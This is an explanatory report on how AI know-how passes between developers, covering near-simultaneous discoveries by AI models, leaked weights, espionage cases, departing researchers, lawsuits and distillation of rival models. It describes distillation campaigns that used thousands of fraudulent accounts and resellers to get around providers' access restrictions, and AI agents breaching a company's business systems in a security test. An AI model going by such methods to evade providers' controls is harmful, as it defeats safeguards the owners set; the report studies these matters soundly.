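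Sung's account is the most useful because it separates having an idea from acting on it. Moonshot had the idea early and decided to spend the money because of o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister first ran in 1954 and a second runner ran within seven weeks. It also says that some of the laboratories that followed OpenAI used several times less compute. It estimates that R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, speculatively, that o1 used 4 × 10²⁵. Knowing that a goal is reachable, and roughly which direction to take, may save a latecomer some failed experiments, though the estimate for o1 is too uncertain to show that it did here.

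OpenAI's graphs had also pointed competitors toward reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have found much of the method independently, but OpenAI strongly influenced the timing of their releases.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in one of the closest multiple discoveries on record. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that even the best algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The models found algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

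OpenAI announced its result on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) went online at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, still the evening of the 26th in California. Anthropic's provenance statement dates the core algorithm to 16 October. An internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens in finding it, with no human input. People then helped improve the presentation.

If the date is right, OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted Anthropic's discovery, which came ten days earlier, though it may well have prompted Anthropic to publish. Anthropic knew of OpenAI's result by the time it posted, because it describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. Anthropic doesn't say when OpenAI made its discovery, so its statement doesn't establish which company was first. Nor does it rule out that a rumour led one of them to try the problem, as OpenAI says happened with Navier–Stokes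 the month before. The evidence for independence is good by the standards of this field, but it comes from the companies' own accounts, and their internal logs would be better evidence.

Both algorithms are deterministic, meaning they make no random choices, and both count the satisfying combinations as well as detecting whether one exists. Refuting the hypothesis didn't require counting, so the two may rest on related techniques. Both companies could draw on plenty of the same published work. Anthropic cites 92 references, including papers from 2024 and 2026 on the mathematics of tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers). Neither company was competing for an immediate product. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

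### Whether similar AI researchers make multiples more common

Merton thought multiple discovery happens because scientists in different places face the same problems with the same knowledge. These conditions apply much more strongly to AI models. The leading ones have learned from largely the same public text, by similar methods, and their owners direct them at similar targets. Scientific American describes AI companies searching the mathematical literature for open problems their models can solve, and finding supposedly hard ones that can be solved by combining known methods. When a new generation of models can solve such a problem, several companies may be able to solve it in the same month.

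Attempts are also cheap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported solving ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Merton complained of the same gap in 1963. It makes the true success rate, and therefore the expected rate of multiples, very hard to work out.

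Similar models together solve fewer problems than equally capable but dissimilar ones. Suppose that two companies' models each have a 30% chance of solving any given problem. If their successes are unrelated, both solve 9% of the problems and at least one solves 51%. If the models always succeed and fail together, both solve the same 30%, so multiples are more than three times as common, but the total solved falls from 51% to 30%. Real models lie somewhere in between, and measuring how strongly their successes are correlated would take statistical tests on many problems.

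Shorter projects, however, leave less time for independent discovery. A human project may take two years, so a second group has time to finish before it hears of the first. If a model takes only 88 hours and its owner announces the result at once, the second group has to be working on the same problem that week to find the result independently.

Two famous cases in two months aren't enough to show that multiples have become more common. Both concerned well-known problems, which attract the most attempts, and journalists are more likely to report a near-tie than a result that only one company obtained. The best reason to expect more multiples is that companies now have their models do much of their research, so the same reasoning applies to methods for training AI. But unlike mathematicians, who publish their results, AI companies mostly keep their best training methods secret, so two companies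 could find the same method in the same week and never learn that they had.

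## Theft, leaks, extortion and departing employees

An AI company that publishes nothing can still lose its know-how. In theft by intrusion, an outsider breaks into the company's systems and copies material. In insider espionage, someone who works there takes it for a competitor, a foreign government or a business of their own. In a leak, someone with legitimate access releases it to the public. In extortion, the company hands it over under threat. Leaks are the easiest to study because anyone can see what was released. A thief or spy usually supplies a single recipient, who has good reason to keep quiet.

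### Where the law draws the line

US law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue anyone who acquires it by *improper means*, such as theft, bribery, espionage, or persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent derivation are not improper means, so a company can lawfully work out a rival's secret through its own experiments. Patent law is stricter, because even an independent inventor can infringe a patent.

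Under trade-secret law, Meta was free to rebuild GPT-3 from OpenAI's paper, since published information is no longer secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot were also free to work out for themselves how to train a reasoning model. But a contract can forbid what trade-secret law allows. It is also unsettled whether training on a rival's outputs in breach of its terms of service counts as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

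### Leaked models

A thief who steals a model's weights can skip training it, but does not learn how to train the next one. Companies still guard their weights most closely, because training is the most expensive part of the work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, and puts the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

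According to RAND, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. The clear case is LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. The weights appeared on the forum 4chan within a week, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests, so anyone with a good graphics card could now run a model roughly as capable as GPT-3. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

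Hobbyists and small developers gained the most from the leak. OpenAI and Google already had better models, and Meta's paper had described LLaMA's design and its training data, which all came from public sources. The leak may not have changed much in the long run, because in July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. If Meta would have done so without the leak, the leak gave the public a strong Meta model about four and a half months early. But the leak may have influenced Meta's decision, since it left Meta with much less to protect.

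RAND's doubtful case is a Mistral model that someone posted on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further, though users found that it came close to GPT-4 on some tests. In both leaks, the developer had given copies to people outside the company and someone passed one on, so neither seems to have involved a break-in.

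### Stolen ideas, chip designs and data

Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told US senators in April 2026 that thieves had already taken three other kinds of trade secret from AI companies or their suppliers: algorithmic secrets, hardware designs and training data. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives one example of each.

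In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, and stole details of how it worked. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* report. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public or the police. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data was stolen. The public learned of the intrusion from the *Times* about 15 months after the staff did.

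Nobody has shown that a rival used what the hacker took, and it would be hard to show because a stolen idea would leave no obvious trace in a company's product. A lone hacker could hardly have used the ideas, but could have sold or posted them.

The hardware theft Toner cites led to the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer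 of one Chinese company and founded another, telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for trade secret theft.

The jury heard that Ding intended to help two organisations controlled by the Chinese government. The Department of Justice does not describe any machine that he or the organisations built with Google's secrets, and the charges did not require one. Such a conviction establishes that someone took secrets for another's benefit, but not that a rival learned to do something new. Toner adds that stolen chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those. The software would have been easier to use, at least for a company that already had many chips.

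The data came from Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training material. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026 hackers tampered with a widely used piece of software, and Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code.

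Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the files stolen from Mercor were allegedly offered for $1 million, without exclusive use. Mercor pays its contractors more than that in total each day. If the files contained a good share of the contractors' work, buying them would have cost a developer far less than paying for the work itself. The breach might also have exposed how Mercor's customers develop their models, and Meta paused its contracts with the company within days.

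How much a rival could have learned is unclear. Toner told the senators that hackers had seized four terabytes of data, much of it probably suitable for training advanced models. But the gang itself supplied that figure, and Kannegieter points out that outsiders don't know how much of the material was expert work and how much was information about the experts. The stolen data reportedly included video interviews, which take up a lot of space. By Nolan's rule of thumb, 4,000 hours of video would fill four terabytes.

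A Chinese developer that wanted such data could also buy some. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk relays a Forbes report from August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, and that Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. The $500 million is a rough estimate from two people in the business. These purchases make it harder to attribute a Chinese model's improvement in law or medicine to theft, though they don't entitle the buyers to the datasets that Mercor made for OpenAI or Anthropic.

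### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint did not explain what the engineer meant to do with the recordings. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, not stealing trade secrets, and has pleaded not guilty.

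OpenAI's assurance does not cover know-how shared in conversation, which a microphone captures best. Someone in a meeting could easily mention which training method worked, although a trillion weights are too many to read aloud. If the device recorded such a remark, a search of OpenAI's servers for missing files would not reveal it.

Later that month the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. They got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and Slack messages. It said Cathedral had not accessed source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found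 in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed off the access the same day.

Unlike a spy, Cathedral wanted people to know what it had done. Its test therefore gives some idea of how exposed an AI company's ordinary office systems are, but not of how often others get into them. The hacker who took OpenAI's secrets in 2023 also found them in employees' messages, so a company can keep its weights safe and still lose valuable ideas.

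### Extortion

There seems to be no public case of a developer handing over a model or a training method under threat. The Mercor breach comes closest, because it involved an extortion gang. But gangs like Lapsus$ usually steal data and then demand money not to release it. If the victim refuses, they sell or publish the data. The Next Web (2026) reports that Lapsus$ began auctioning Mercor's data, so any buyer would have acquired it through theft and a sale.

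Criminals acquire a model through extortion only if they demand the model itself. Most would rather have money, because a model is little use to them and takes many chips to run. A government might well prefer the model, and could threaten an employee's family or the company's business in that country to get it. A company that gave in would probably never admit it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this kind of extortion is rare.

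### Researchers who change jobs

Toner notes that algorithmic secrets often travel between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change employers. For example, Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, started Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the scaling laws behind it. A reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, after about six months.

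That would be replication in Cottier's terms, but the task would have been very different from EleutherAI's. Anthropic's founders already knew which methods had failed and how a large training run behaves when something goes wrong, so they had no need to take documents.

The law allows departing employees to take their general skill and experience to a new job, and California, where many leading AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. A specific secret remains protected even if someone has memorised it, as the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in a 2008 case about a client list. But a former employer can seldom prove that an engineer's suggestion came from a memorised secret rather than from skill, whereas there is usually a record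 if the engineer downloaded a file before leaving.

Where the law permits, a company can slow the spread of know-how through departing employees. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some departing staff in Britain to agreements not to join a competitor for up to a year. Much of what a researcher knows could be out of date after a year, but tacit knowledge should last longer. Companies also compete for people because of what they know. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, offering some of them packages reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars or more.

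Companies cannot easily guard against foreign spies by hiring fewer foreigners. The Star reports that federal and California law bars OpenAI from excluding people by nationality, and that policy researchers think such exclusions could seriously slow American AI research. OpenAI would lose a great deal of lawful know-how while preventing an unknown amount of theft.

### What courts have decided

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI was hiring its employees to get its trade secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. A month earlier xAI had sued one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI.

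In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI, though she allowed xAI to file a revised one. OpenAI had hired eight people from xAI, and the complaint made fairly specific allegations about some of them. But Lin found no facts in it suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal anything, or that they had used stolen secrets once they worked there. A company has to allege much more against a rival than against its own former staff, because hiring a competitor's employees is not in itself misappropriation, even if some of them may have kept files.

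An older dispute over self-driving cars ended better for the company that complained. Waymo, Google's sister company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before leaving to start a business that Uber soon bought. Uber settled in February 2018, during the trial, by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. Uber's chief executive said he didn't believe any of Waymo's secrets had reached Uber, and because the companies settled, no jury decided the question.

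### How well companies guard their secrets

In 2022 Cottier knew of no case of anyone leaking or stealing a model like GPT-3, but had not searched thoroughly. Two people who worked on security at Anthropic couldn't think of an example either, though one of them, Nova DasSarma, pointed out that nobody would detect a fully successful theft. Cottier expected the temptation to steal models to grow as they became more capable and stayed closed, and thought that the best hackers, especially those working for states, might eventually find stealing a model cheaper than replicating it.

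RAND's study suggests that such hackers would have had a good chance of succeeding. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five levels of security, ranging from keeping out amateurs to withstanding a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND judged that no company could yet protect an internet-connected model against such an operation, and that developing the necessary defences might take around five years. It also listed simpler measures that the companies had not fully adopted, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people read them.

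The size of a leading model's weights makes them harder to steal. They take up terabytes, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Most employees also need only to run the model, which they can do without being able to copy it.

These measures do little to protect algorithmic secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed at RAND two years later. A company could restrict each idea to the few people who need it, but its researchers would learn less from each other, and the company might lose more from slower research than from theft.

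### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented comparison, because historians have read both sides' records. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium device the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. The device used *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, closely followed the American design.

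The US government had itself published an official account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, three days after the attack on Nagasaki. The report described the reactors that made plutonium and the main ways of enriching uranium, but left out implosion. Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin stresses how useful the translation was to the Soviet bomb project. The project's leaders let only a handful of people see the stolen documents, but the thousands of others who had to build reactors and factories could read the report.

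David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It could not save more because Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build an industry to process it, and check the stolen figures by experiment. They ran these checks partly because the project's chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected disinformation. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, reportedly said that uranium seized in Germany had saved about a year, so that uranium may have saved as much time as a good part of the spying.

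The comparison works better for stolen training methods than for stolen weights, because training methods are useless without chips, much as the bomb design was useless without uranium.

The thefts also took a long time to come to light. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The public learned about Hall only in the 1990s, and in 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another Soviet spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, who had died four years earlier.

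## Training on a rival model's outputs

A developer can learn from a rival's model without stealing it, by asking the model questions as any customer can and training its own model on the answers. AI researchers call this distillation, though the term originally had a narrower meaning.

### From probabilities to answers

Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, introduced the term in a 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that was cheaper to run. A network that classifies pictures gives each category i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

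p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The *temperature*, T, is normally 1. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "car". The probabilities are then about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. Unlike a human label of "cat", these probabilities also show that the animal looks more like a dog than a car. Raising T to 3 changes them to 70%, 26% and 5%, which makes the resemblances easier to learn from. The small network, called the student, trains to match the probabilities of the large one, called the teacher.

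The researchers tried this on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The large network misread 67 and a small one trained in the ordinary way misread 146, but a small one also trained to match the large one's probabilities misread only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

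A developer can use the 2015 method on its own language models or on open-weight ones, because it can see all their token probabilities. API customers get the chosen words and at most the probabilities of a few alternatives. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that the original method therefore doesn't work through an API, and that what people now call distillation is better described as making synthetic data.

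The developer sends the teacher a set of questions, throws out the poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in November 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A teacher can also write training problems for the student or grade its answers.

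The weights of o1 never left OpenAI's servers. The researchers changed only the weights of Qwen, which already had its own design and long pre-training. Toner told the Senate that developers can't use distillation to steal a whole model, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building one.

### Where it fits among the routes

Distillation resembles several other routes. The distiller uses a product that is on sale, and may break the seller's terms by doing so. Like a replicator, it ends up with a model that can do some of what the original does, but it learns little about how the rival made the original. For example, Claude's answers can train a student model to fix software bugs without revealing what data Anthropic used or which experiments failed. A company that relied on those answers would therefore need new ones for each new ability.

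Written-out reasoning is a partial exception, because it contains the model's steps as well as its answer. Companies therefore guard it more closely than the answers. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's.

The owner's consent varies too. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster Flash versions, and companies mostly tolerate academics who distil for research. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. Thinking Machines Lab used an open Chinese model to generate some of the training data for Inkling. These developers used much the same procedure as the companies now accused of theft.

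A developer can distil a rival's model by accident. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that collects text from the web now has this problem.

### The accusations

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

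Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges (about four fifths), Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for more than 150,000 (under 1%). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. They mostly wanted examples of coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

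On 23 April the US government took up the accusation. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused mainly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers, but also called models built this way fragile, because their makers depend on access that others can cut off.

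On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quotes the advisory's central claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy for developing AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

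Two days later, Anthropic gave higher figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges to help train three versions of Qwen. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's replies, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

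Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude to help build its reinforcement learning exercises and research new network designs. This would be using Claude for engineering work rather than distilling it, because no model is trained on Claude's answers. Such work could pass on know-how that distillation does not.

All these counts come from Anthropic's own records. The company competes with the developers it accuses, and it has long supported restricting chip exports to China and says distillation strengthens the case for doing so. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't check them. An exchange may also be anything from a one-line question to hours of programming.

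### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers who openly described what they did. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), also from Reuters, covers more than 80 papers and patents. In one, researchers in a military intelligence unit in Beijing wanted a model that could work with sensitive source code, which they couldn't entrust to a foreign company's model in daily use. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors social media.

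Other cases in the same review involve distillation in its older sense of shrinking a model. The National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and Reuters mentions no American teacher model. A count of Chinese papers on distillation may therefore overstate how many draw on American models.

Reuters' larger review, in November, covered more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents. In the government documents, officials encourage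 distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

These papers show that the practice is common, since the researchers had no reason to invent it. They are much weaker evidence of how China's best models were developed, because most of the student models they describe were small or specialised.

### The Chinese replies

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. China's embassy called the White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. After the US threatened sanctions in July, China's commerce ministry said the accusation had no factual basis, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国军方利用美国AI模型训练国防系统* (2026). The ministry also called it a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 by distillation.

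Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Inkling's training data supports the ministry's point about American companies. But although the technique was similar, the permissions differed. Moonshot had published the weights of the model that Thinking Machines used, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and forbids customers to train competing models on its output.

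The Shanghai Jiao Tong team raised a different worry in its own paper, warning that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

### How much a student gains

The clearest measurements come from the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its own R1 model, which nobody disputes it was allowed to do. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science).

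| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight student scored nearly as high as its teacher on MATH but more than 20 points lower on GPQA, which depends more on factual knowledge. Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%, so the smallest student's score reflects little knowledge of graduate-level science.

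For a small model, distillation also worked much better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought the 32-billion-weight Qwen to only 47% on AIME, and ByteDance and Tsinghua's improved version brought it to 50%. Even the 7-billion-weight distilled model beat both results.

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text. Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5, the student model, on up to 18 trillion, thousands of times as many. The student could make use of the smaller dataset only because of this pre-training.

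Epoch AI estimates overall that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but it calls the evidence weak. The saving in pre-training compute depended heavily on the test: it was several-fold on GPQA but a hundredfold or more on MATH. Two other comparisons cover a broader range of abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods Ai2 used. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. The Olmo comparison measures a saving in training text and the OpenAI comparison measures a saving in model size, and neither translates easily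 into a saving in compute.

If each exchange ran to 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes in Interconnects, the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have given two of the accused companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training. Lambert therefore thinks the two companies had enough to improve their models meaningfully, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely support a serious experiment. However, researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers makes a student model worse, for reasons they can't predict.

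The answers also save a developer from producing such text itself, either by running its own models for longer, which takes chips, or by paying experts to write out solutions, which costs far more. At Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute and points out that getting accounts is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

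### Why reinforcement learning still matters

Lambert doubts that distillation explains China's progress, mainly because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do itself. A student model that only imitates its teacher has no examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher wouldn't make. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they reveal little about which mistakes this student tends to make. Producing the student's attempts uses most of the compute, and the developer must also supply exercises that are hard to cheat on and programs that grade them reliably.

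DeepSeek trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning from a teacher model or any other source. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and R1, which started from a few thousand polished examples, did better. The examples helped, but R1-Zero learned to reason without them. Its pre-training data may still have included AI-written text.

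This argument seems right about where the largest gains come from, but it understates how much a rival's model can contribute. Anthropic reports that some of the companies wanted tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A company could get both tasks and grades from a rival's model, then train its own model on that model's own attempts. Lambert thinks DeepSeek is very unlikely to have used Claude as a grader during a live training run, because its access was spread over so many accounts, but that objection doesn't apply to collecting tasks in advance.

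In its R1 paper, DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond AI's current limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### The main factor or one of several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

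Toner takes a similar view. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thought this must help them somewhat, but judged it unlikely to be the main factor in their progress. Several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, seemed to her at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. She warned Congress against basing policy on the assumption that China's progress rests solely on theft.

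The American agencies may have secret evidence for their stronger claim. The evidence that they and the American companies have published is mostly about how much the Chinese companies took, not how much it helped them. Anthropic's own experiments are more relevant to that second question. It says they found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese companies could do for their own models.

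In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, creating something like a natural experiment. Z.AI missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. The safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

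If these accounts are accurate, distillation mattered enough to affect a leading developer's schedule. But they come from unnamed people, who don't say how much of the delay the safeguards caused. Z.AI also continued its work, and on 23 November it released another model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one with 750 billion weights. Moonshot switched to other teachers, so nobody has yet seen how a Chinese developer would fare without any American teacher. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, will make any later delays harder to interpret.

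### Whether it is theft

No US law forbids distillation itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to develop competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract. Toner adds that if distillation lets a developer re-create a competitor's training data, it might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Many people call distillation theft. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, listed it among methods "to steal and subvert American AI". Calling it theft assumes that the outputs contain protected knowledge, that the distiller obtained them improperly, and that the owner lost something.

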